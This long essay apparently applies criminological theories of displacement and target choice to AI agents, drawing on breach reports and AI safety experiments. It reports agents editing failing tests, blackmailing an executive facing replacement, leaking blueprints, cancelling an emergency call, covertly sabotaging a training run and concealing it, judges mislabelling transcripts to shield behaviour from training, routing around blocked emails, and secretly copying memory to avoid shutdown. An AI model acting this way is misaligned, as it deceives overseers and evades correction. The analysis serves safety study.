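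Guerette and Bowers, in *Assessing the extent of crime displacement and diffusion of benefits* (2009), looked for displacement in 102 evaluations of situational prevention projects. These contained about 570 checks for displacement, since one evaluation might look for crime moving both to nearby streets and to other times of day. Displacement appeared in 26% of the checks. In 27%, crime also fell among people or places that the project had not covered, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits.

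*The Evidence on Displacement*, a guide from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, reports that crime moved to other places in 23% of the checks for this effect, while the benefits of prevention spread to other places in 37%. Displacement to other targets, the type most relevant here, was more common. It appeared in 26 of 80 checks (33%), while benefits spread to other targets in 24%. In 13 studies with enough data to compare amounts, less crime moved to other places, on average, than was prevented.

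These percentages show how often displacement appeared, not how large it was. According to the guide's appendix, two reviewers recorded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement, and the figures should be treated as a general indication. Some displacement also goes unnoticed, for instance when offenders move to another police district or switch to a crime that victims rarely report. But even if the true rate were twice as high, offenders would still quite often give up.

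The guide attributes this mainly to ordinary human limits. Offenders know only a few techniques and areas, have limited time, and often find a new target not worth the trouble. A casual shoplifter whose local supermarket improves its security is unlikely to travel across town to steal from another. When new identification procedures greatly reduced cheque fraud in Sweden, researchers found no sign that offenders had switched to other crimes. People with stronger motives, such as addicts and career criminals, are more likely to look for alternatives.

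Agents lack several of these limits. A capable model knows many techniques and can try twenty alternatives in minutes, and it still has a task to finish after its first attempt fails. Displacement could therefore be much more common among agents than among burglars. Diffusion of benefits may also be weaker, because it happens partly when offenders hear about a prevention project and overestimate its reach, and an agent that starts each run without memories won't know about the project. The human evidence suggests a remedy, since blocking an offence can make legitimate ways of meeting the same need more attractive. For an agent, that could mean being allowed to report that part of a task is impossible without losing credit for the rest.

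### Blocked goals and available means

Robert Merton's 1938 theory of innovation explains why an agent with a respectable goal might look for improper ways to reach it. Merton argued that American society urged everyone to get rich while giving many people no legitimate way to do so. Some of them kept the goal and replaced the means, for example by stealing, and Merton called this innovation. He also described four other responses: conformists keep both the goal and the approved means, ritualists follow the rules after giving up on the goal, retreatists abandon both, and rebels replace both with their own.

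The coding agent's goal is forty passing tests, and it has no legitimate way to reach it. If it edits the test, it is an innovator in Merton's sense. If it repairs what it can and reports that thirty-nine tests pass, it is closer to a ritualist. An agent with a standing goal of its own resembles the rebel, because it pursues something the company did not assign. The opportunity account thus predicts that agents will misbehave as innovators, whose targets have some connection to the assigned task.

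In 1960, Richard Cloward and Lloyd Ohlin pointed out that illegitimate means, like legitimate ones, are unevenly distributed. A poor teenager can't become a professional thief without someone to teach the trade and someone to buy the stolen goods. A blocked goal pushes people to look for other means, and the means available to them determine which offence they commit. Similarly, two AI agents that face the same broken test may act against different targets because only one can edit the test file. Lemieux and Abouzeid, who applied these theories to 18 AI incidents, regard the availability of illegitimate means as a condition for innovation.

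An experiment on coding agents gives Merton partial support. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave five models twenty small programming tasks. In each task, one of the five tests contradicted the written specification, so no correct program could pass them all. Three of the models cheated in most of their runs, either by editing the test file or by writing code that made an exception for the contradictory case. Ozer and Nti also put pressure on some agents by telling them that they had failed repeatedly or faced shutdown. A blocked goal was enough for these agents to cheat without this added pressure, and the effect of the pressure did not survive a statistical correction for testing several hypotheses at once.

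Ozer and Nti then added a sentence stating that the specification takes priority over any test that contradicts it. No agent cheated in the 280 further runs, which included two more models. This is an impressive result for situational prevention that took one sentence, but it complicates the comparison with Merton. Some agents may have cheated because they misjudged which of two conflicting instructions mattered more, whereas a thief in Merton's theory knows that theft is forbidden.

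### The objection that motive matters

Critics of situational theories say they don't explain why some people offend and others in the same position don't, which the critics consider the most important question. Cohen and Felson could reply that they were explaining changes in crime rates. If the number of empty houses doubles while the number of potential thieves stays constant, the empty houses explain the change in burglary, whatever made those people thieves. As Yar explains, routine activity theorists accept that social and economic conditions can produce motives, but deny that a motive is sufficient for a crime.

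This is a fair defence when potential offenders are plentiful, but AI developers can't assume that they are. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of its runs, while the two Claude models never cheated on the same tasks with the same files. Since the opportunities were identical, the difference must come from the models, and a theory that takes inclination as given can't explain it. A developer would be foolish to spend the whole safety budget on limiting opportunities when training can apparently make such a difference.

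Situational theories are better at predicting whom an agent offends against than whether it offends. Even on the choice of target, the evidence from The Hague is seriously limited, because everyone in the data was a burglar and so had roughly the same aim. The study shows that distance strongly affects which homes burglars choose, but it can't show whether someone with a different aim, such as revenge on a former employer, would ignore distance and travel across the country for one particular target.

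Every number in the study is therefore consistent with the goal account, under which convenience can already determine the choice among targets of the same kind. Evidence against the account would have to show that offenders with different aims choose the same targets when they face the same opportunities, or that one offender's targets change completely when only the opportunities change.

### Crime without distance

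Routine activity theory requires an offender and a target to meet at the same place and time, but Yar argues that computer networks largely remove both conditions. Someone in Brazil can reach a server in Norway almost instantly, and thousands of others at the same moment. If every target is equally close, distance can't explain why an offender chose one of them. Yar concludes that the theory's core concepts apply online to a significant degree, but that the differences are too large for the theory to be transferred unchanged.

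One reply is that networks also have distances. An agent can open some machines immediately, needs a password for others, and can reach a third group only by getting through two other systems first. The number of steps measures effort, much as travel distance does for a burglar. The agent and its target also don't have to be active at the same time, since an agent can upload a malicious package today and affect a computer that installs it next week. The original requirement then becomes that some connection exists between them and that no guardian interrupts it.

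Studies of human victims of cybercrime give opportunity theories mixed support. *Applying routine activity theory to cybercrime* (Leukfeldt and Yar, 2016) analysed six types of cybercrime in a sample of 9,161 people. Visibility clearly affected who became a victim. Accessibility had mixed effects, as did "personal guardianship", the protection that people provide through their own abilities and behaviour. The target's value and technical protection had almost no effect. *A Systematic Literature Review of Routine Activity Theory's Applicability in Cybercrimes* also describes conflicting findings. Digital literacy and awareness of online risks were associated with victimisation in some studies, while in others being more active or accessible online did not raise the risk.

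The weak effect of value resembles the result for property prices in The Hague, and the effect of visibility fits crime pattern theory, since offenders can attack only what they have noticed. The weak effect of technical protection is harder to reconcile with the opportunity account, which implies that securing a target should help. But a survey of victims contains no information about the offenders or the targets they passed over, a weakness that Bernasco and Nieuwbeerta set out to avoid. Many cybercrimes also depend on persuading the victim to cooperate, which technical protection does not prevent. An agent that breaks into servers may respond to such protection quite differently.

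### Which parts need no assumption about an inner life

Some criminological theories depend on the offender's emotions. Robert Agnew's general strain theory, for instance, holds that frustration and other negative emotions turn blocked goals into crime. It would apply to an AI agent only if the agent had these emotions or something that works like them. For this reason, Lemieux and Abouzeid propose that theories about the settings in which crime occurs should transfer to agents more readily.

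Routine activity theory is the easiest to apply to AI agents, because access, visibility, the number of steps to a target and the presence of someone who can stop the action are all facts about the situation. Merton's idea also applies if "goal" means the assigned task and "blocked" means that no permitted action completes it. Even the conditional logit model needs less psychology than the word "utility" suggests, because its weights summarise a pattern in the choices, which can exist without deliberation. Bernasco and Nieuwbeerta compare burglars to animals looking for food, which get good returns for their effort without knowing any rule that describes their behaviour.

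A guardian can physically block an action whatever the offender thinks, but a warning deters only if it changes the offender's decision. Ozer and Nti told some of their agents that a human auditor would review every change to a file after the task. The warning had no effect that remained significant after statistical correction. This suggests that developers should rely more on guardians who can intervene than on warnings about them. It doesn't show that guardians are useless against agents, since this auditor would arrive after the cheating and could not have stopped it.

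### Cases in which the two accounts diverge

The goal and opportunity accounts often give the same prediction, for example about a monitor that blocks edits to a test file. The table lists cases where their predictions differ, on the assumption that an agent with a standing goal thinks an attack is worth the risk and sees no advantage in waiting.

| Situation | First target on the goal account | First target on the opportunity account |
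|---|---|---|
| A faulty test blocks the task. The agent could also disable a monitor that has no effect on the test. | The monitor | The test file |
| The agent can finish its task by permitted means, and finds a password for a large computing account. | The computing account | None |
| The agent needs some data that is on both a well-guarded oversight server and a stranger's poorly secured one. | The oversight server | The stranger's server |
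| The developer locks the grader, but the agent can still reach an answer key in another team's folder. | The oversight system | The answer key |
| The agent reads that an engineer will replace it next week, which makes no difference to its current task. | The engineer or the replacement process | Whatever blocks the task, if anything does |

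## How human hackers and insiders choose targets

Computer crime involves a wider range of motives than the burglaries in The Hague. Thieves, spies and resentful employees attack similar systems, and investigators can sometimes work out what each wanted. Hackers also work more like AI agents than burglars do, because hackers look for reachable machines, usable passwords and ways round obstacles.

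Most outside hackers seem to get in wherever they can, and their goals matter more once they are inside. This pattern has important exceptions, and it works differently for insiders, who already have access.

### Where the figures come from

The broadest source is Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*. It analyses more than 31,000 security incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, using records from almost a hundred contributors, including incident response firms, police forces and insurers. More than 22,000 of these incidents were breaches, meaning that someone was confirmed to have obtained data without permission. Verizon, a telecommunications company, also gathered records in bulk from large public extortion campaigns, and it acknowledges that very common crimes such as ransomware may be overrepresented.

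*M-Trends 2026* (2026) is based on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025 by Mandiant, a security company owned by Google. These cases are more detailed but probably less typical, since they come from organisations that brought in specialist investigators.

A third source lists software flaws instead of victims. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of security flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. It had 1,526 entries in February 2026.

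None of these sources covers everyone a hacker might have attacked. A breach reaches Verizon's data only if the attack succeeds, somebody notices it and a contributor learns of it. The data leave out organisations that attackers considered and passed over, so they are better evidence of how attackers got in than of why they chose a particular victim.

### How intrusions begin

Attackers most often get in by exploiting a software flaw. This was the first step in 31% of the breaches in Verizon's data, excluding those caused by insider error or misuse, and in 32% of the Mandiant investigations where the company could identify a first step. Stolen credentials were the first step in 13% of Verizon's cases and 9% of Mandiant's. But Verizon found credential abuse at some stage in 39% of breaches, so stolen credentials also help intruders who got in another way.

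Verizon found that third parties played a part in 48% of breaches, while Mandiant gives third-party compromise as the way in for only 5% of intrusions. Most of this gap is probably due to different definitions. Verizon counts a breach if the attacker exploited a flaw in software the victim had bought, whereas Mandiant counts only intrusions in which the attacker first got into another organisation's accounts or systems. Mandiant's figure is therefore the better guide to how often hackers reach one organisation by breaking into another.

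A single break-in can create many victims when it compromises a service that many companies use. In 2025, hackers stole digital keys from Salesloft Drift, an application that companies had connected to their accounts on the business software platform Salesforce. The keys opened those accounts, so using the application was enough to make a company a possible victim. The hackers could take its data without finding a weakness in its own systems.

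Much of this activity is indiscriminate. Using a research partner's records, Verizon found attempts to exploit 991 of the flaws in the CISA catalogue over twelve months. Attempts on nearly half of these were persistent, appearing on an average of 96% of days. Only 20% of the persistently targeted flaws had entered the public register of vulnerabilities in 2024 or 2025, so organisations had had plenty of time to fix most of them. Near-daily attempts on old flaws look much more like automated sweeps of the internet than plans against particular organisations. These figures count attempts, though, and most may have failed.

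Such sweeps have plenty of openings to find. In Verizon's data on more than 13,000 organisations, the organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the catalogued flaws that scanners detected, and the median repair took 43 days.

Attackers also tend to stick with flaws they already know how to use. Verizon examined about 1.4 million daily observations of roughly 1,000 flaws, and estimated how likely each flaw was to be exploited again within 30 days. The probability fell to about half its original level once a flaw had gone unused for 30 days, a quarter at 90 days, and an eighth at around nine months. Verizon explains that attackers can build tools and keep scanning for vulnerable machines for only a limited number of flaws at once. Their preference for familiar techniques resembles the preference for familiar places that crime pattern theory describes.

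But the method of entry is only indirect evidence of how an attacker chose the victim. A spy who chose a ministry months earlier may also get in through an old flaw in one of its servers.

### How ransomware groups find victims

Ransomware locks an organisation's data so that criminals can demand payment for its return. Verizon found ransomware in 48% of breaches, and considers many of these attacks opportunistic. In its view, the victims' industry and revenue mattered less than whether somebody had their passwords or they had left a security flaw unfixed.

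About 96% of the ransomware victims whose size Verizon knew had fewer than 1,000 employees. This mainly shows that being small and obscure is little protection. It doesn't show that criminals prefer small victims, because most organisations are small.

The evidence on leaked passwords has a similar problem. Among ransomware victims with a recorded leak in the preceding year, half had one within 95 days before they appeared publicly as victims. This timing is weak evidence that leaks led to attacks, because many of the small organisations in this dataset would have had a recent leak by coincidence. They had a median of seven leaks a year, or about one every 52 days. A better test would compare the victims with similar organisations that were not attacked.

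The market for stolen access is more informative, because it separates getting in from choosing whom to extort. Some criminals, known as initial access brokers, specialise in getting into organisations and selling the access. In the offers that Verizon examined, access typically cost about $700 for an ordinary account and about $1,300 for an administrator's. Mandiant reports that brokers generally get in opportunistically, then advertise each victim's revenue, industry and country. Some buyers look for victims in particular countries or with particular levels of revenue, and some won't buy access to hospitals, governments or critical infrastructure because attacking them seems too risky.

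A simple formula describes the process:

P(victim) = P(exposed) × P(chosen, if exposed)

Here P(exposed) is the probability that a broker gets into the organisation, and the other term is the probability that a ransomware group then picks it. Suppose there are 1,000 companies, 100 of them large. Brokers get into 90 of the small companies and five of the large ones. A group that wants rich victims buys access to all five large companies and ten of the small ones. A third of its victims are large, compared with a tenth of all companies, so its victim list shows a preference for size. The other 95 large companies also fit the group's goal, but it couldn't buy access to them because no broker had got in.

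This market leaves less and less time to inspect a victim. In intrusions that involved such a hand-over, the median time between the first group's earliest activity and the second group gaining access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Mandiant attributes this largely to automation, since the first group often installs the second group's software directly. That is too little time to research a company, but a group may set its criteria in advance, or collect many footholds and decide later which ones to use.

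Mandiant describes an organisation that was compromised twice through the same distributor of fake software. First, a malicious advertisement led a user to download a fake version of a popular program, and the distributor gave the resulting access to a group that stole customer data and deployed ransomware. While Mandiant was still helping the organisation recover, somebody there ran another of the distributor's fake programs, and the distributor gave that access to a different group. This time, the security staff were already on alert and removed the intruders within two hours. The distributor apparently didn't need to know anything about the organisation either time, because its users had come to the fake programs themselves.

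Ransomware groups also have a financial reason to attack widely. In Verizon's data, 69% of victims refused to pay, and the median payment fell from $150,000 to $139,875. If most attacks earn nothing, a group can make more money by attacking many organisations than by studying a few carefully.

The groups' own lists of victims are a poor guide to which targets they prefer. Many groups publish the names of organisations that haven't paid, but some also repost old breaches or invent new ones to seem more successful. Organisations that pay quickly may never appear. Verizon compared published victims with known payments and found that the median group had received only about 9 payments for every 100 victims it claimed. Verizon considers this low enough to suggest that many of the claims could be false.

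### State groups that pursue a chosen organisation

Unlike criminals who only need a victim that can pay, spies may want a particular ministry's documents, which they couldn't get by breaking into badly secured shops instead. Espionage is the best evidence in computer crime for the goal account, since the target's relevance to the spy's aims matters more than its defences.

Spies' long stays in their victims' networks are consistent with careful target selection, but don't prove it, because spies also try harder to hide. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, intruders had been present for a median of 14 days before somebody detected them. The median was 122 days for espionage and nine days for ransomware, where the attackers usually reveal themselves by demanding money. Mandiant's evidence about what the spies stole is more direct. In several intrusions by different Chinese espionage groups,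 the attackers looked for particular people or subjects.

In one case, suspected Chinese spies broke into an online software company and used its access to enter an American government body and legal organisation, where they sought files on national security and international trade. The Chinese state group Silk Typhoon breached the US Treasury by a similar route. According to Verizon, it exploited a flaw in another company's cloud-based support service.

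Patience matters because an organisation usually has many possible entrances. Suppose each supplier, old server or careless employee gives a spy an independent 10% chance of getting into a ministry. With five routes, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With thirty, it is 96%. A criminal who finds one route closed can move on to another organisation, while a spy has reason to try another route into the same one. Both responses are forms of displacement.

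The spy's goal still influences the choice of entry point. A software supplier is useful only if it has interesting customers, so the spies may have chosen the supplier as carefully as the files. Other espionage looks more like collecting access in case it proves useful. Google, which owns Mandiant, saw at least four groups exploit a flaw in the business software SAP NetWeaver before a patch was available, and six more afterwards. The later groups included several suspected Chinese espionage groups. In the activity investigators observed, the intruders only secured their access and explored the systems. They may have intended to decide later which victims were worth more effort.

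### Different goals behind the same entry point

The best comparison involves flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint, a program that organisations use to store and share documents. Mandiant found that suspected Chinese spies and a financially motivated group both exploited these flaws in 2025. The spies mostly established a foothold and explored, while the criminals went on to deploy ransomware. Attackers with different final objectives thus used the same entry point.

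This is the sort of evidence the burglary study lacked, but it falls well short of an experiment because the groups also differed in skill and resources. Investigators also infer a group's motive partly from what it does. They might have called the spies criminals if the spies had deployed ransomware, so some of the match between motive and action may be circular.

Verizon's regional figures provide a rougher comparison. Among breaches with a known motive, espionage accounted for 3% in North America and 36% in Asia and the Pacific. Yet in both regions attackers most often got in through software flaws, followed by stolen credentials and then phishing. The data they took varied more. They obtained secrets, Verizon's category for highly sensitive information, in 28% of breaches in Asia and the Pacific, compared with 13% worldwide. Verizon warns that the mix of organisations contributing data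 from the region may explain part of the difference.

Attackers sometimes break in through systems that have almost nothing to do with their final goal. Mining and energy companies use cellular modems to connect sensors at remote sites, and many of these modems no longer receive security updates. Verizon's scans found 45,000 to 50,000 outdated modems with a management page open to the internet. Attackers use such devices as relays to disguise attacks on other organisations, and may want nothing else from the modems' owners.

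There are many exceptions, in which the attacker's goal affects how they break in. About a quarter of the espionage incidents in Verizon's data involved deceiving people. Some spies, for example, pose as recruiters and spend a long time gaining the trust of a target's employees. Criminals can be just as deliberate. One group that Mandiant tracks phoned company help desks, pretended to be employees and asked for password resets. Voice phishing, which requires a live conversation with the victim, was the second most common way attackers got in across Mandiant's investigations, at 11%. These attackers had to decide whom to call, but they didn't necessarily choose an organisation because it mattered more than others.

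Intruders can also choose their final objective opportunistically. Mandiant describes some thefts as wholesale, with intruders taking whatever data they could reach. In 70% of its investigations, it saw no attempt to make money. Some of those intruders were spies, but others may not have had time to reveal what they wanted.

Once inside a network, hackers with very different final aims often want similar things. Many steal passwords and information about the network because these help them stay inside, move to other machines or gain wider permissions. This is the human behaviour that most resembles instrumental convergence. Opportunity also affects what they take, since intruders usually collect the passwords that their first foothold lets them reach.

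Ransomware groups increasingly attack systems that would help the victim recover, such as backups and the services that control employees' accounts. In one intrusion that Mandiant investigated, a group gained access through a fake browser update installed from a compromised website. About 70 minutes later, it handed that access to a second group, which began exploring after another 45 minutes. The second group eventually stole terabytes of data, destroyed the backups and deployed ransomware. Although the entry was opportunistic, the group destroyed the backups deliberately, because a company that can restore its own data has less reason to pay.

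Some intruders also turn off logs that could reveal them. Human offenders therefore attack guardians, but these examples don't suggest that guardians are usually their first targets. The intruders disable logs and destroy backups after getting in, when those systems obstruct their objective. The goal account predicts this if the goal is a ransom, and the opportunity account predicts it because the intruders can now reach those systems.

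### What insiders do with access they already have

An AI agent working inside a company doesn't need to break in, because its developer or user has already given it files, accounts and tools. This makes its position closer to an employee's than to an outside hacker's. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a policy memo from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, recommends that the US government treat AI models in sensitive work as potential insiders. It defines insider risk as authorised access combined with damaging actions, whether or not the insider intends harm.

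In these three cases, what the insiders took or damaged closely matched their jobs, and the access they already had was enough to do serious damage. Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official with access to counterintelligence files, gave counterintelligence information to a hostile state. Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, sent classified reports and diplomatic cables to online news outlets. Terry Childs, San Francisco's principal network engineer, denied the city administrative control over parts of its network.

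The match is partly true by definition, because someone without authorised access wouldn't count as an insider. These are also famous cases, and the list leaves out everyone with similar access who did nothing. The cases show what access makes possible, but not why these people acted. Hanssen's goal is especially hard to separate from his access, because a counterintelligence official can reach exactly the information a foreign state would want.

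In Verizon's data, deliberate misuse by insiders accounted for just under 4% of breaches, while ordinary errors accounted for nearly 9%. Where Verizon knew the motive for misuse, convenience appeared in 60% of cases, money in 33%, and espionage and grudges in 4% each. In a typical convenience case, an employee who wants to work from home knowingly breaks a rule by emailing company files to a personal account, with no wish to harm the company.

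That employee may be the closest human equivalent of an agent that breaks a rule to complete its assigned task. Which files the employee sends depends on what the job requires and what they can access. They hardly consider which victim would be most valuable, as an attacker usually would. Verizon's 60% figure depends on what employers detect and report, so it shouldn't be used as a forecast for agents. For example, software that blocks sensitive emails will catch people sending files home more easily than it will catch someone copying information by hand.

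For insiders who act for money, the choice of target depends more on their goals. Verizon finds that when managers misuse data, they most often do so to benefit themselves in a future job. A sales manager about to join a competitor might have access to many files, but will take the customer list. Verizon recommends reviewing the activity of people with sensitive access when they leave, a simple check that has uncovered numerous breaches in its dataset.

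A grievance can make harming a particular employer or colleague worthwhile to an insider who gains nothing else from it. Verizon's 4% may understate how much this motive matters. Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if data reached someone unauthorised, so the figure would leave out an employee who wiped a server in revenge without leaking anything. It is therefore weak evidence of how common grudges are among people who destroy data.

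Access doesn't explain who offends, either. Verizon's contributors consistently report that a small group of employees commits many of the policy violations in an organisation. Some of those employees may have unusual jobs that make violations more likely, but many presumably have colleagues with much the same access who follow the rules. Similarly, Ozer and Nti found that some AI models often cheated on tasks where others never did.

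North Korean IT workers use false or stolen identities to get jobs at foreign companies and earn money for the regime. Unlike most insiders, they have a motive before they have access. They made up most of the malicious insiders in Mandiant's 2025 investigations. Their employers included banks, hospitals, government bodies and hospitality companies, which suggests that many will work for whoever hires them. They went undetected for a median of 122 days, the same as the spies. They are perhaps the closest human parallel to an AI model that behaves well in order to be deployed, although much of what they want is the salary, which they can get by doing the job.

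### Costs that differ for an AI agent

Pistillo and colleagues call the insider risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that human staff pose. The comparison is reasonable for what either could do with the same access, but less convincing for what they would choose to do, because agents face different effort and risks. They also acknowledge that models that behave harmfully in adversarial tests may not do so in use.

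Searching for targets may take an agent much less time and effort than it takes a human. Human hackers already automate their scans, but they have limited time to build tools and follow up on what they find. Verizon assumes that attackers can pursue only a limited number of flaws at once, but notes that AI could make this assumption wrong. An agent can also investigate many possible targets during a single task. In one hacking test in 2026, an agent scanned about 9,000 hosts. The more systems an agent examines, the more likely it is to find a badly guarded one that belongs to somebody with no connection to the task.

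An agent may also care about different features of a victim than human criminals do. A ransomware group needs victims who can pay, so revenue matters even when its methods are opportunistic. An agent that cares only about its task needs victims that have something useful, such as a missing file or a place to run a program, and it can get these from a charity as easily as from a bank. It therefore lacks one reason that human criminals have for ignoring poor victims.

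Fear of punishment deters human criminals from attacking some organisations. Some ransomware groups, for example, refuse to attack hospitals and government bodies. An AI agent can't go to prison. Its developer might shut it down or retrain it, but that would deter it only if it has goals that extend beyond the current run. Developers therefore shouldn't expect agents to avoid hospitals for the same reasons criminals do. They would need to train or instruct agents to avoid such targets, or use controls that block access to them.

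A spy agency can spend months on one organisation because its staff remember the goal and build on earlier work. An agent whose run ends after an hour, with no memory or notes for the next one, can't do that, but it can try many routes within the hour. Like a spy and unlike a ransomware group, an agent told to retrieve one particular file gains nothing from an easier victim unless that victim leads to the file. If a developer blocks the direct route to the file but leaves the task in place, the agent may look for a way through a supplier or a stranger's server.

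## Experiments with staged temptations and impossible tasks

Researchers can run one AI model hundreds of times and change a single email or test between runs, so experiments can show how the same agent acts when given different opportunities, which data on human hackers can't. Most of these experiments were designed to measure how often agents misbehave. They reveal less about which targets agents choose, since most offer only one tempting target.

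### Why the executive was the target

Anthropic ran the blackmail scenario described earlier 100 times on each of 16 models from several developers. The main version combined a goal conflict with a threat of replacement. A second version kept the threat but removed the conflict by giving the model no goal and a replacement with the same priorities. A separate espionage scenario had a goal conflict but no threat of replacement. In it, the model read emails guaranteeing that it would stay in operation, and a supposed competitor that shared its goal asked for confidential defence blueprints.

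| Model | Blackmail: goal conflict and replacement | Blackmail: replacement only | Leak: goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |

Anthropic also ran control versions with neither a conflict nor a threat. The executive's secret was still in the inbox, but no model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak came from a single run of Llama 4 Maverick. So an exposed target wasn't enough without a reason to attack it. This fits routine activity theory, which assumes a likely offender, but it rules out the cruder idea that agents attack whatever is vulnerable.

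The reason for blackmailing seems to differ between models. GPT-4.1 stopped when the goal conflict disappeared, so it had probably been pursuing the goal in its instructions. Claude Opus 4's behaviour hardly changed, which looks more like the result of a standing goal of staying in operation, though there are other possible explanations. Some models reasoned that they had served the company well, so shutting them down must be bad for it. Others distrusted the claim that the new system had the same priorities. Anthropic suspects a mixture of self-preservation, bad reasoning and suspicion.

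The executive was the obstacle and his secret made him vulnerable, but the scenario also left the model few other options. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change his mind and that his likely successors agreed with him, so getting him fired wouldn't help. Anthropic narrowed the choices deliberately because models are easier to compare when they all misbehave in the same way. It also warns of a "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which a model that finds an affair and a shutdown plan side by side may assume that it is supposed to use both.

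A few runs did not go as expected. Claude Sonnet 3.6 once wrote to the executive's wife, posing as an automated security system, and Gemini 2.5 Flash once revealed the affair to the whole staff. Both models changed their method, but they were still trying to stop the same executive.

Models acted against different targets when Anthropic gave them different opportunities. With the same instruction to serve American interests, models threatened an executive in one scenario and leaked blueprints in another. In a third, highly artificial scenario, the executive was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model could cancel the call to emergency services. Seven of the ten models in the published results canceled the call in more than half of their runs.

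Changing the goal mostly affected how often the agent misbehaved. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 eight different goals in the espionage scenario, including pairs of opposites. The leak rate ranged from 2%, for a goal of putting ethical principles first, to 84%, for one of protecting individual autonomy. Whenever it leaked something, it leaked the blueprints. This supports the opportunity account only weakly, because the competitor had asked for nothing else.

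A more informative version of the experiment would add a second executive who has an equally embarrassing secret but no role in replacing the model. If models threatened both executives, vulnerability to blackmail would explain the choice of targets better than the threat of shutdown would.

### The same scenarios on newer models

The 2025 rates from *Agentic misalignment* are a poor guide to later models. *From 8B to Frontier*, a replication on 22 models from nine developers, found rates of 0–1% for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the blackmail, espionage and emergency scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 also scored 0% on blackmail. Telling these models that nobody would review their actions made no difference. But Gemini 3.1 Pro blackmailed in 95% of runs, leaked in 97% and cancelled the emergency call in 86%.

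Models may score low partly because they recognise the test. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, identified the blackmail scenario as a test and described how the scenario was designed to manipulate it. Anthropic declined to publish full results on such scenarios for an earlier model, Claude Haiku 4.5, for a similar reason. According to a passage from that model's documentation, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the model often said that it was being evaluated, so Anthropic didn't trust the results to represent its behaviour in real emergencies.

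Some direct evidence suggests that a model's behavior depends on whether it believes its situation is real. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider this question, the model blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was being evaluated.

The replication also shows that a model can attack one target and spare another. Kimi K2.6 blackmailed the executive in 71% of runs but let him die in only 4%. Qwen 2.5 7B never blackmailed, apparently because it couldn't carry out the plan coherently, but it leaked documents in 49% of runs. The scenarios use different emails, characters and tools, so the differences in rates don't establish what each model prefers, though they do show that results from a single scenario can be misleading.

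### Workplaces with more room to manoeuvre

Some of the same researchers later built scenarios that left agents freer to decide how to act. In one, from *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro works on a training project at an AI company. In the scripted history, the agent has objected that the training would remove another model's ability to withdraw consent, and the project lead has overruled it and restricted its right to post messages.

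In the main example, the agent considered cancelling the training job, but reasoned that this would alert the staff, who would restart it. The agent instead found a data file that the training program loaded without checking, and replaced its contents with zeros. The job then ran normally and had no effect on the model. The agent reported success, and admitted what it had done only when the project lead asked specific questions.

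Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11 of them. It used various methods, including editing configuration files and rewriting code. This suggests that the agent targeted the training run because of its objection, while access and the risk of discovery determined which part it changed. The agent bypassed its supervisor instead of acting against her.

In the same study, Lynch and colleagues tested more cleanly whether an agent's aims matter. They gave AI judges 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds. The judges had to label whether the model followed its instructions, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". The researchers also told the judges in the prompt that transcripts with this label would be used to discourage similar behaviour in future models.

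Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls. The researchers then reversed the consequence, so that training would discourage the behaviour in transcripts labelled "compliant". Mythos Preview's error rate fell to 16.7%, and Claude Opus 4.8's fell from 74.4% to 3.3%. The transcripts and the agent's access stayed the same, so the expected effect on training must have caused most of the errors.

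This is the best experimental evidence for the goal account. Nobody had instructed the judges to protect such refusals, and training is one of the targets that instrumental convergence predicts. The pattern also appeared in a longer task, in which an agent conducted an audit and then wrote the label. That makes a standing goal more plausible, since the aim carried over from one task to another. But the aim seems to have been to preserve behaviour the judges approved of, not to seek power.

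The judges also needed no extra access, because writing the label was their job. When the researchers let them decline to label, the Claude judges mostly refused, but between 4.4% and 26.7% of their answers were still wrong labels. Judges from other developers made far fewer errors in the original test, but the researchers had chosen transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend.

Another scenario resembles displacement, because an agent that found two routes closed kept its aim and looked for a third. Claude Opus 4.5, working as an assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic, believed the company was misreporting a safety result. Company leaders reviewed its concern and told it to drop the matter. It later tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message, and it couldn't post in a channel shared with other companies. It then gave a hesitant junior researcher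 the evidence and helped her word a post for that channel.

One Gemini agent facing shutdown behaved much as Omohundro's chess robot would. It copied its memory files to a public site. When its operator asked it to remove the copy, the agent made a secret one, but it didn't attack the operator.

The researchers searched for these examples using scenarios they had adjusted to particular models, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro's output also described the sabotage scenario as a possible evaluation. The model secretly sabotaged the training in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, a difference too small to show that this affected whether it sabotaged the training.

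### Coding tasks that an honest agent can't finish

Impossible coding tasks are closer to agents' everyday work than blackmail scenarios are. For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took existing programming problems and changed the tests to contradict the written specification. An agent that follows the specification fails these tests, so any agent that passes has cheated.

The researchers told agents to stop and explain if they found a faulty test, and never to modify the tests. On realistic tasks involving several files, GPT-5 still cheated in 76% of cases when one test expected the wrong answer, and in 54% when the tests contradicted each other. On self-contained programming problems with one wrong test, it cheated in only 2.9%.

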